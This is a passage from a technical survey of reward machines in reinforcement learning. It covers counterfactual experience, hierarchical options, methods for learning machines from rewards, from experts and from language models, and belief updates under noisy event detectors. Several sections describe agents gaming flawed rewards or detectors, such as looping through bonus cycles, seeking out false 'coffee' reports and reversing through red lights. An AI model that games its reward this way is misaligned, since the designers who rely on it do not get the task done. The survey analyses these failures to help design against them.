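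The option learns to go to the nearer machine, although this roughly halves the task return. A larger bonus multiplies both numbers in the middle column by the same factor, so the nearer machine still has the higher value. More training doesn't help either, because the option is already optimal for its own reward. The high-level policy can't correct the mistake because it can only select "get coffee", and both routes belong to that edge. CRM assigns a value of 0.9 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.28 to the step onto the nearer machine and 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66 to the step onto the farther one, a large enough difference to justify the longer walk.

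A designer who knows about the two machines can give each its own event and its own next stage. This creates two options, and the high-level policy can learn which one to use depending on where the agent is. But the designer has to foresee every choice that matters later.

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when an agent can choose only among options, and never individual actions, its best policy is in general worse than the best policy for the underlying task.

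Newer convergence results do not remove this limit. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove the first convergence rates for option learning on tasks that never end, where the aim is the highest average reward per step, and their results cover hierarchical reward machines. The expected squared error in the Q-values falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k iterations, so ten times as many iterations leave about a tenth of the squared error. But the Q-values still converge to those of the best policy that selects among the given options. They also prove these rates only for algorithms that update every state and option at once, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot that visits one state at a time.

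### Experiments on grids

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four domains. In the office domain, the agent had to learn four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four marked locations, all without breaking a decoration. It switched to the next task after every episode. The learning rate was 0.5, γ was 0.9, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. They ran each method 60 times.

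All Q-values started at 2, which is higher than the return from any delivery, so the learners favored untried actions. Even the plain product-state learner therefore had the kind of simple exploration aid that Koenig and Simmons recommend, and any advantage of CRM was in addition to the benefit of that aid.

CRM quickly learned to perform all four tasks optimally and far outperformed Q-learning on product states. The hierarchical method was ahead of CRM early on, but its lead didn't last. When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, the methods ranked in the same order but CRM's lead over Q-learning shrank. With four tasks, CRM can use a step from any one of them to improve the policies for the other three.

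The Minecraft-like grid had ten tasks of up to five steps. The five-step task "get gem" requires wood, a workbench, iron, a toolshed and an axe. Across ten random maps with six runs each, the gap between Q-learning and the other two methods was much larger than in the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues called Q-learning alone hopeless in this grid because rewards were so rare.

The hierarchical method's inferior policies matter more under some measures than others. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 104 steps where the best takes 100. It earns 96% of the best possible reward per step, but with γ = 0.9 it earns only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the best discounted return. They therefore report reward per step. Comparing methods across papers requires checking which of the two measures each graph shows.

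### Experiments with continuous states and actions

In the water world, the agent is a ball in a box full of moving colored balls, and it can accelerate in four directions. Each of its ten tasks is to touch balls of certain colors in a given order. In the strictest tasks, it fails if it touches any other color. Because positions and speeds are continuous, the experiments used a deep Q-network instead of a table. On ten random maps with two runs each, CRM found the best policies, both when one network learned all ten tasks and when it learned only the strict sequence red, green, blue. On the ten tasks, the hierarchical method again improved faster at first but ended with worse policies than CRM.

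These comparisons count environment steps. At each step, the product-state learner trained on 32 stored examples, while CRM trained on 32 per machine state, so CRM also did more learning per step.

The last domain, HalfCheetah, is a simulated running robot with six joints. The agent chooses a force for each joint, so there are infinitely many possible actions. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of two tasks. They designed the second task to be ideal for the hierarchical method and difficult for CRM.

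In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed 9 laps on average and the hierarchical method about 6. The robot trained with CRM slowed down before each point so it could turn around quickly. With the hierarchical method, it ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, because the option's reward did not depend on what came next. The plain product-state learner did no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

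In the second task, the robot runs in one direction past B, C, D and E to F, and earns a reward of 1,000 only at F. The reward machine is a chain of six states that advances at each point. The hierarchical method learned to reach F in fewer than 90 steps. It got a bonus at every point, and running to each point as fast as possible is close to the best way to reach the last one. With CRM, the robot reached F in 120 steps, but only in some runs.

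CRM helped little here because the robot can't earn the 1,000 in any machine state without reaching F. In the first task, a robot trying to reach B may stumble onto A, and that experience is useful for the stage that requires A. In the second, changing the imagined stage doesn't bring the robot closer to F. Counterfactual experience makes rewards less sparse only if the agent, at one stage, sometimes happens to do something the machine rewards at another.

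The sample savings had a price in computing time. These are the average running times that Toro Icarte and colleagues report for the methods without shaping:

| Domain | Q-learning or deep equivalent on product states | CRM | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
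| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, run to F | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

CRM makes one update per machine state, and the hierarchical method makes one per edge. With several tasks, both methods do this for every task's machine, which is why the time rose from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes. The updates can run in parallel, and on a graphics processor they added little time for a single task.

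### Imagining other goals and other times

*Do It for HER* (2026) extends counterfactual experience beyond the machine state by combining CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. CRM changes the stage in each recorded example, while hindsight replay changes the goal. The combined method first copies an attempt once for each automaton state, then applies hindsight replay to each copy, so an automaton with six states yields twelve artificial attempts from one real one. Relabelling the goal can provide a reward where relabelling the stage alone would not, as in the run to F, but the task must have goals that can be swapped in this way.

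*About Time* (2025) describes timed reward machines, which add clocks so that a task can include deadlines or minimum delays. The agent keeps the real machine state but imagines other clock readings and delays. In one test, a taxi must pick up a passenger, pass a green location and reach the destination within several time limits. Agents with the imagined times earned significantly higher returns and finished episodes sooner than agents without them, both in this test and on a grid of ice with holes.

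### Several objectives at once

Some designers want to choose among policies that make different trade-offs between objectives. In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) run one reward machine per objective in parallel and treat the combination of their states as a single machine state. The reward is a list with one number per objective. They add CRM to Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of possible return lists for each product state and action. The algorithm discards a list if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining lists form the Pareto front.

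Aronis and colleagues ran their test on a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewards the sequence A, B, B and the other rewards B, A, A. In some versions the agent can complete a sequence only once, and in others it can do so repeatedly. In some versions, completing a sequence also ends the episode. Each learner had 50,000 steps, and the runs were repeated with 30 random seeds.

CRM learned faster in every version. It made the biggest difference where A, B, B earned a reward once and B, A, A earned one any number of times without ending the episode. The best policies there differ in how often they complete B, A, A before turning to A, B, B. Pareto Q-learning alone found only a couple of points on the Pareto front, but with CRM it found the whole front. Without CRM, it found one good policy early and kept improving its estimate of that policy, so its estimates for the alternatives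 always lagged behind and it discarded those policies as inferior. CRM updates all the stages evenly, so the estimates for the alternatives can catch up.

The result was less clear when both sequences could repeat. CRM again found the whole front, but the policies that Aronis and colleagues reconstructed from it often landed near the middle of the front when run for only 200 steps. Plain Pareto Q-learning scored higher on hypervolume, which measures the area the front covers, while CRM scored higher on expected utility, the average value over 50 weightings of the objectives. CRM also took more computing time, with 0.8 minutes versus 0.5 in the simplest version and 7.5 minutes versus 3 in this one.

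### What the machine state leaves out

A reward machine records everything about the past that the reward depends on, but an agent that can't see the full state of the environment may need to remember other things as well. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) studies such a case, a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which a reward machine with one non-terminal state can express. Giving the agent this machine's state would therefore provide no information about the path.

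Malegaonkar and colleagues used reward machines to analyze what each reward encourages an agent to remember, but did not give their agents the machine states. They trained five neural networks with different kinds of memory and one without memory. They trained each network with and without an exploration bonus, an extra reward for seeing something new within the episode, using ten random seeds per combination.

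Without a bonus, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of test episodes on the invisible path. An exploration bonus called E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 17 to 63%, but raised that of the widely used LSTM only from 14 to 17%. The network without memory did worse with the bonus, so exploring more helped only networks that could retain what they found.

In another task, the agent had to find an object near the start and remember it when choosing between two exits. A reward machine for this task has to store which object it was, so the reward does depend on what the agent needs to remember. Three of the networks with memory performed at chance, around 50%, without a bonus and reached 91 to 98% with the E3B bonus. They could all remember one fact once they had learned to look for it. In a third task, the environment showed ten symbols on a fixed schedule, and the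 agent had to repeat them in reverse. The bonuses had almost no effect there because the agent had nothing to seek out.

The path grid also shows that more frequent rewards do not always help more. A reward of 0.1 for each new step forward along the path raised a network called RetNet from 16 to 75% without an exploration bonus, and adding the E3B bonus reduced this to 61%. Frequent tiny rewards for re-entering known squares did not change the best policy, but they left every network with memory at 7% or below. A small penalty for each step off the path also left the best policy unchanged, since a perfect agent never leaves the path. With this penalty, all the networks learned to stay on squares already found to be safe, and none reached the goal in testing. Adding either of two exploration bonuses stopped the better networks from getting stuck this way, even though one of the bonuses averaged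 only 0.3 times the penalty.

These experiments used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from actions that its current policy chose. CRM can't be added directly to an on-policy algorithm, because the policy chose the action for the agent's real stage, not the imagined one.

### Choosing a method

Q-learning on product states, with high initial Q-values, is a sensible baseline for any small task because it needs little computation and converges to the best policy for the machine. If it learns fast enough, no other method is needed. An on-policy learner can also use the product state, and may be limited to that.

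CRM is the default choice for an off-policy learner, as long as the stage doesn't change how the environment behaves. To test in advance whether CRM is likely to help, a designer can record some steps from a random agent, run each step through the machine from every machine state, and count how many would earn a reward. If a random agent without coffee often wanders into the office, CRM will give the learner plenty of rewarded steps to learn from. If the count is no higher than for the real stages alone, as in the run to F, most of the extra computing will be wasted early in training, when the agent most needs help.

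The hierarchical method suits tasks where rewards are too rare even for CRM, and where finishing each stage as soon as possible leaves the agent in a good position for the next. The designer can check the second condition on paper by looking for stages that can end in several ways, such as at either of two coffee machines, or stages where the agent's final speed or direction affects what follows, such as a turn. If there are only a few such stages, splitting them may be enough. If there are many, the method may still provide a good policy early in training, and CRM could in principle go on learning from the hierarchical agent's steps because it is off-policy.

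## Learning or generating a reward machine

All the training methods above start from a reward machine, but sometimes the designer cannot write one. The designer may have a reward signal without knowing the rule behind it, an expert to imitate but no reward, or only a description of the task in words. Researchers have developed methods for each case, though most still need the designer to provide a labelling function, which can be assumed for now to detect events correctly.

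### Learning the machine from rewards

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn the machine and the policy together. The agent detects events and receives a reward at each step, but it doesn't know which sequences of events earn the reward. It keeps a current guess at the machine and repeats this loop:

1. The agent runs an episode, learning with QRM on the current machine, and records a trace of the events and rewards.
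2. It runs the same events through the machine. If the machine outputs the rewards that the agent received, the agent keeps it and starts another episode.
3. If any reward differs, the agent stores the trace as a counterexample. It then finds the machine with the fewest states that reproduces every stored trace.
4. It resets its Q-values and continues with the new machine.

Step 3 uses a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The agent uses it to look for a one-state machine that fits the traces, then a two-state machine, and so on until it finds one.

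This example uses the coffee task without decorations and omits the steps on which nothing happens. The first guess is a machine with one state that never gives a reward.

| Events | Actual rewards | Predicted rewards | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | One state. The office always earns 1. |
| office | 0 | 1 | Two states. The office earns 1 only in the second, and either event leads there. |
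| office, office | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Two states. The office earns 1 only in the second, and only coffee leads there. |

One state is enough to explain the first trace, but the resulting machine rewards the agent for walking straight to the office, which produces the second trace. Visits to the office have now earned both 1 and 0, so the machine needs another state. Two two-state machines fit both traces, because the agent hasn't yet seen what follows a visit without coffee. The solver happened to return the wrong one, and the third trace ruled it out. The three traces still don't determine what a second visit to the coffee machine does. The solver could return a reward machine in which a second cup cancels the first, and the agent would discover the error only by collecting coffee twice before a delivery.

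Xu and colleagues prove that this loop converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the rewards have no noise, some reward machine describes them, and episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For the office, with 108 squares and three machine states including the end state, this minimum is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, but their experiments there used episodes of 1,000 steps.

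Finding the smallest machine is also NP-complete, so the solver can be too slow to use on large problems. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that builds a tree with a branch for each trace and merges states as long as the resulting machine still fits the traces. The convergence proof doesn't cover this method, although it usually found optimal policies.

They tested it in three environments, with ten runs each. In one, a car had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads, and it received a single reward at the end of the drive. The joint method learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other learners were still near zero reward after two million. On four office tasks it needed 150,000 steps, and the others reached 60% of the best reward in 200,000. One of the other learners was Q-learning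 with a list of the events that had occurred so far. The list didn't record the order or frequency of events, so this learner was a weak baseline on tasks that depend on either.

In one run with the car, the learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events possible on that map. The guarantee covers only such sequences, so the machine may give the wrong rewards on another map where other sequences can occur.

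During training, a wrong machine mainly slows learning. The agent still learns from the real reward at its current stage, but the counterfactual examples for other stages contain errors until a counterexample exposes them. The method also can't help the agent find its first reward. Until then, a one-state machine that always outputs 0 fits every trace, so the agent has no stages to guide it.

### Noisy rewards

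Joint inference fails if the same events can earn slightly different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) illustrates this with a mining task. The agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market where prices fluctuate. If the same sequence of events ends with platinum selling for 0.95 one day and 1 the next, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both traces. If the sequences differ in some irrelevant detail, the solver can add states to explain the difference in price, and the machine keeps growing.

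A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. The designer supplies a bound on the noise, and a trace counts as consistent if every reward is within this bound of the mean the machine predicts. When a trace is inconsistent, the agent first tries to adjust the means without changing the machine's structure, and solves for a new machine only if that fails.

Suppose the bound is 0.1 and the machine predicts 1 for selling gold. A sale at 0.95 fits this prediction. If the next sale earns 1.12, the prediction is too low, but 1.035, halfway between the two rewards, fits both. If the agent then goes to the market without ore and earns 0, no prediction is within 0.1 of both 0 and 1.12. The solver must add a state to separate visits with ore from visits without it.

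Corazza and colleagues prove that the learned machine converges to one with the correct expected rewards, which is enough for an optimal policy. They assume that noise never completely hides a difference in means, so two reward distributions that both fit inside a window twice as wide as the noise bound must have the same mean. A reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another spread evenly between 0 and 1 violate this assumption, because the second range contains the first but their means differ.

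In ten runs on the mining task, Corazza and colleagues' method learned faster than an alternative that replayed each surprising trajectory 20 times and averaged the rewards. Ordinary joint inference timed out as it tried to fit ever larger machines. On a farming task, the replay method got stuck because the agent could rarely repeat the same trajectory. Without the noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

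If the bound is too low, the solver treats noise as structure, as ordinary joint inference does. If it is too high, the solver can merge gold and platinum into one stage, and the agent then has no reason to prefer the more valuable ore.

### A machine that remembers what the agent can't see

The smallest reward machine that correctly predicts the rewards can be useless when the agent sees only part of the environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between three rooms joined by a hallway and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. A one-state machine that outputs 1 for the event "ate cookie" predicts every reward correctly, but it doesn't help the agent remember whether it has pressed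 the button or which room it has already checked.

Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine whose state helps to predict what the agent will see next. They call a machine "perfect" if the current observation o, machine state u and action a predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

Pr(next o, r | history) = Pr(next o, r | o, u, a)

The perfect machine for this task has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. A three-state machine would also allow an optimal policy, because the agent could always check the blue room first. But to select machines by whether they allow an optimal policy, the learner would have to work out the best policy for every candidate.

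Testing the definition directly would also take a lot of computation, particularly if observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead look at the events detected at each step. For each machine state and set of current events, they count how many different sets of events came next in the recorded traces. They then choose the machine, up to a maximum size, that minimizes the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all steps.

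For example, an agent in the hallway can next see the orange room, the green room with or without a cookie, or the blue room with or without a cookie. The one-state machine allows all five possibilities, for a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61. A machine whose state records that the cookie is in the green room allows only three (the orange room, green with a cookie and blue without one), for a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

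A perfect machine provably exists, for a suitable labelling function, whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, which are probability distributions over the environment's possible states. An optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original task. Given unlimited traces from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimizes the sum.

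But an imperfect machine can minimize it too, because the counts depend only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose one button put the cookie in the green room 90% of the time and another put it in the blue room 90% of the time. Remembering which button the agent pressed would be useful, but the same events could follow either one, so remembering it wouldn't lower the sum.

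In three partially observable environments, agents that learned a machine and a policy together significantly outperformed the deep learning methods A3C, PPO and ACER. QRM improved the results further, but its guarantee doesn't hold here. An agent that finds a cookie in the green room shouldn't use that step as a counterfactual example for the "cookie in blue" stage, because the step would be impossible in that stage. The simulated gene therapy had the same problem, since the stage affected what happened next. If the learned machine doesn't keep track of something important, the agent may never find a good policy, even if the machine predicts all the rewards correctly.

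### Recovering a machine from an expert's behavior

A designer who has an expert to imitate but no rewards to learn from can still infer the stages of the task from the expert's choices. If the expert walks left from (4, 6) one time and down another time in the same office, they must be remembering something, such as whether they already have coffee.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, turn this into a constraint. Let τ and τ′ be two histories of environment states, and let π(a | s, τ) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s after history τ. If

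π(a | s, τ) ≠ π(a | s, τ′)

for some state and action, the two histories must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver looks for a machine that satisfies every such constraint. Shehab and colleagues' earlier method, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), required the event labels. The new one also works out the labelling function, by grouping environment states that have the same effect on the machine. A separate step then fits the rewards with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the expert's policy optimal.

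The result is never unique, because different machines can produce identical behavior. In the coffee task, suppose γ = 0.9 and another machine gives 0.45 for picking up coffee, −0.05 for each further step while carrying it, and 0.5 less than the original when the episode ends with the coffee in hand. The return on the four-move route is 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.0405 + 0.3645 = 0.729, the same as with the original machine. The two machines also give the same return on every other route, so watching the expert can't show which one is correct. Shehab and colleagues call such machines policy-equivalent and aim for one with as few states as possible. The method can't recover a stage that never changes the expert's behavior.

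The observed histories also have to be long enough. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of |S| × u² is sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S| × u² combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate state. A longer history must repeat one of these combinations, and cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves both machines in the same final states. Longer histories therefore can't rule out a candidate that satisfies all the constraints from histories up to this length.

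For a 4 × 4 grid and a four-state machine, the formula gives a history length of 256 steps. In practice, 9 steps were enough to recover a task of patrolling four rooms in order. But the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and even at 9 steps, the expert treated 414 million pairs of histories differently, which took almost 25 GB to store.

The "active" part of the method avoids most of this work by choosing which histories to ask about. It starts with short histories and collects many candidate machines that fit them. It then searches for pairs of longer histories that lead to the same machine state in about half the candidates and to different states in the other half. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the method eliminates the half in which they lead to the same state. If the expert acts the same way, the method can't eliminate either half, because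 the expert can take the same action in different machine states.

On the patrol task, the search started from 1,152 candidates. In 96.6% of 30 trials, it had eliminated all but the correct machine and its renamed copies by a history length of 13. Random questions still left 378 candidates on average. The active method took about 59 minutes and stored 0.15 GB of constraints, while the exhaustive method took two hours.

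These grids had only 16 squares, and the method was given the expert's exact action probabilities. It also assumed that the expert balances reward against randomness optimally. Anyone working from recorded demonstrations has to estimate the probabilities. If an expert happened to go left 7 times out of 10 after one history and 5 times out of 10 after another, someone naively comparing these frequencies would take the difference as evidence for two stages. Shehab and colleagues leave robustness to such errors for later work and describe their method as a foundation rather than a complete practical tool.

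Mistakes are harder to detect here than in joint inference, where the agent keeps receiving rewards that can show the machine is wrong. A machine learned from an expert may be the only definition of the task, leaving no separate reward to check it against. If the expert has an irrelevant habit, such as always taking a different corridor in the afternoon, the machine may include it as part of the goal.

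### Generating a machine with a language model

A language model can write a reward machine from a description of the task, without traces or demonstrations. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a written description and an image of the environment. GPT-4o produced the reward machine, Python code to detect the events, and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key".

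A second model then acts as a critic. It checks the machine for unnecessary states, missing events such as dropping a key, errors in the task logic, and rewards that the agent could exploit. It also reviews the Python code. The first model revises its work over several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any round.

In the DoorKey task, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. The generated machine gives 0.2 for picking up the key, subtracts 0.2 for losing it before the door is open, and gives 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the square. The agent trains on the sum of these rewards and the environment's own reward, so the machine mostly acts as a shaping reward. The policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, which lets it reuse what it learned about "pick up a blue key" in a task about red keys.

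Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds. On three hard grid tasks with locked doors, the agent with a generated machine reached nearly perfect rewards. Ordinary deep Q-learning made no progress on these tasks, and neither did a version with a curiosity bonus or a language model that chose the actions directly. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, an agent with a generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while PPO alone barely began the task. The gains were less consistent on simulated robot-arm tasks, but the generated machines led to higher success rates than the sparse reward on most of them.

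Part of the advantage came from information the other learners didn't have. For the grid tasks, the Python functions read the simulator's internal data, such as what the agent was carrying and whether a door was open. A robot with only a camera would have to detect these things itself.

A person had to intervene in three of the seven environment groups that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list. In one, the model's output did not account for the agent dropping the key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled them. The other four groups included 1,000 grid tasks, for which only another language model judged the machines. Larger models wrote correct machines more reliably in that test. Models are much better now than GPT-4o, so people may need to intervene less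 often today, but these types of mistake are still worth checking for.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues guarantee that the machine's rewards preserve the optimal policy if no loop through the machine earns a positive total and the final reward is larger than everything the agent could collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet these conditions, but the printed machine for the robot arm doesn't. Moving near the object earns 0.20, grasping it earns 0.40, and dropping it earns −0.40 and returns the machine to its initial state. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping therefore earns 0.20, and eight rounds earn 1.60, more than the 1.50 for success. If dropping the object returned the machine to "near the object" instead, the loop would earn nothing.

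The conditions discourage the agent from avoiding the goal, but they are also too weak to stop it from taking a slower route with more bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, a direct 10-step route has a return of about 0.91. A 12-step route that collects a bonus of 0.2 halfway has a return of about 1.09, so the agent learns to take the longer route.

The printed machine for the two-door task, UnlockToUnlock, has a different fault. It moves to its final state as soon as the agent enters the goal room, so an agent that enters before picking up the ball never gets the machine's reward of 1 for the ball. The agents could still learn the task because the environment rewarded success separately. Without that separate reward, an error in a generated machine would become part of the task. A designer can find loops that yield a net reward with a standard graph algorithm in a fraction of a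 second, which is more reliable than asking another model to find them.

### Splitting a machine among several agents

When a team shares a task, the designer may want to give each agent its own smaller machine. Suppose one robot clears a desk and another then puts coffee on it. If they learn as a single agent in the 108-square office, that agent has 108² = 11,664 pairs of positions and 16 pairs of moves, so it needs 186,624 Q-values for each machine state. If they learn separately, each robot needs only 432 Q-values for each state of its own machine.

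Neary and colleagues proposed a test for such splits in 2021. For each agent, they merge the states of the team's machine that differ only in events the agent can't detect. If the smaller machines running together behave like the original, the team finishes its task exactly when every agent finishes its part. In this example, the second robot must be told when the desk is clear. Otherwise, the same delivery would count only some of the time, and no machine based only on the robot's own events could separate the two cases.

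Smith, Neary and Topcu automated the search for a valid split in 2023, so the designer doesn't have to assign the events by hand. But a valid split can still be inefficient. It may give most of the work to one robot, or send each robot to the far side of the building. The robots' separate success rates also give only a rough estimate of the team's. If each of two robots completes its part in 90% of episodes, the team succeeds in between 80% and 90%, depending on how often they fail in the same episode.

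## Event detectors and what happens when they are wrong

A reward machine gets all its information about the environment from its labelling function. In a grid world, the designer can write this function as a list of squares. A robot has to detect "coffee" with cameras and other sensors, which make mistakes. A false event changes the reward machine's state just as a real one would.

### How errors accumulate

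Suppose a detector falsely reports "coffee" on 1% of steps, independently each time. The chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One false report puts the machine in "has coffee", where it stays until another edge applies. To keep the chance below 5%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per step.

A false "office" report in u₀ changes nothing, because no edge there depends on it. But a false "coffee" followed by a false "office" completes the task. If both detectors have a 1% false-positive rate per step, an agent that stands still for 100 steps receives the delivery reward about 26% of the time.

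Counterfactual experience spreads these errors, because CRM applies each label to every machine state. If the agent has no coffee, a false "office" report is harmless in the machine's actual state, but CRM also uses it to create a training example in u₁ with a reward of 1.

Detectors can also miss events. The agent can often repeat a missed event, for example by going back to the coffee machine. But if picking up an object removes it from the environment, the event happens on only one step, and missing it leaves the reward machine a stage behind for the rest of the episode.

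Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured how detector errors accumulate in GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colors. Five detectors report whether the agent is on something red, green or blue, and whether it is on a circle or a triangle. In one task, the agent must visit all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. They flipped each report at random with a fixed probability and updated the reward machine as if every report were correct. The machine state went wrong in 15% of episodes when the chance of a flip was 0.5%, in 46% when it was 2%, and in 75% when it was 5%.

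### Errors the agent can seek out

The flips in this test were independent of what the agent did, but other errors depend on the situation. Suppose a detector always reports "coffee" on one of the 108 squares, where there is a shelf of empty mugs. It is right on the other 107, or 99.1% of the squares. But if the agent's reward depends on these reports and the shelf is closer to the office than the coffee machine is, the best policy is to visit the shelf every time and never deliver real coffee. Testing the detector on a random agent's steps would hardly reveal the problem, because a random agent seldom visits the shelf.

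An agent can even exploit random errors by waiting for them. Suppose it stands outside the office without coffee, with γ = 0.9 and a 1% false-positive rate. Waiting for a false report and then stepping inside has an expected return of 0.01 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.083. This is higher than the return from a real trip if fetching the coffee and coming back takes 24 moves or more.

There is little direct evidence that agents seek out false events for the reward. The closest examples are in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In one task, an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Its detector estimates the probability that each square contains gold, and gives one nearby pyrite square 0.6. An agent that counted anything above 0.5 as gold often dug there and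 went straight to the depot. In a driving task, the camera faces forward, so the agent can't see the traffic light when it enters the intersection in reverse. Agents that trusted the detector often reversed through red lights because it was faster.

In both tasks, however, the training reward came from the true events, so a false event never earned a reward. The agents failed because their record of the machine state was wrong. These results show that a policy can converge on exactly the situations where its detector fails, but not how much more often this would happen if the agent were also rewarded for the false event.

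### Keeping a belief over machine states

One remedy is to replace the single machine state with a belief, a probability for each machine state. If the detector gives a probability P(σ) for each set of events σ, the agent updates its belief b at every step:

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ), summed over all u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

The policy then takes b as an input instead of u. Parac and colleagues give an example in the office grid. Two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on those squares and elsewhere. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

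(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The probability is so low because the sensor has many more opportunities to be wrong than to be right. One report therefore raises the belief in "has coffee" from almost 0 to 0.65, whereas a machine that treated the report as certain would raise it to 1.

The update goes wrong when it treats repeated reports about the same thing as independent. If the agent stays on that square and the sensor reports coffee twice more, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. In the gold task, digging at a square with a 0.3 probability of gold gives a belief of 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, or 0.97 after ten. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig there yields gold or none does. The combined belief can therefore be badly wrong even when each of the detector's probabilities is correct.

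Li and colleagues found that agents with this update dug at the same square repeatedly. In a cleaning task, the agent often stayed in the foyer without entering the kitchen, while its belief that the chores were done kept rising.

As an alternative, Li and colleagues predict the machine state directly from the whole history. In the gold task, this only requires updating the belief the first time the agent digs at each square. For the other tasks, they trained a neural network on 2,000 episodes from a random agent, labelled with the true machine states. Such a network can learn that a second look at the same thing adds no information. They prove that, given an ideal model, this method produces the correct belief in any partially observable environment. The other two methods can fail in such environments even with an ideal detector.

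They tested all three methods on the gold, driving and cleaning tasks and on a simulated robot car, with eight runs each. Agents that predicted the machine state from the history learned about as fast as agents with the true labels and performed about as well in the end. The other two methods worked in only some of the environments. Agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them.

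But the method requires true machine states for training and a new network for each reward machine. Li and colleagues also warn that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that are rare in the training data.

Parac and Ardon's method for correcting the belief needs less data. It estimates each detector's true-positive and false-positive rates from a small set of labelled episodes and adds constraints on what is possible. In GeoGrid, every object has both a color and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is probably a mistake. In their worked example, the task is to reach something red, and the detectors have a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If the detectors report only "red", the belief that the agent has reached something red is 6%. If they report both "red" and "circle", it is 84%.

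These are the success rates on the six-object task, averaged over five runs, with the same random flips in training and testing:

| Chance of flipping each report | Reports taken as correct | Independent updating | Belief with error rates and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

So a belief on its own can do worse than trusting the detectors. But independent updating did better on a second task, where the agent had to avoid triangles. At a 5% flip rate, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 42% for trusting the detectors and 79% for the full method.

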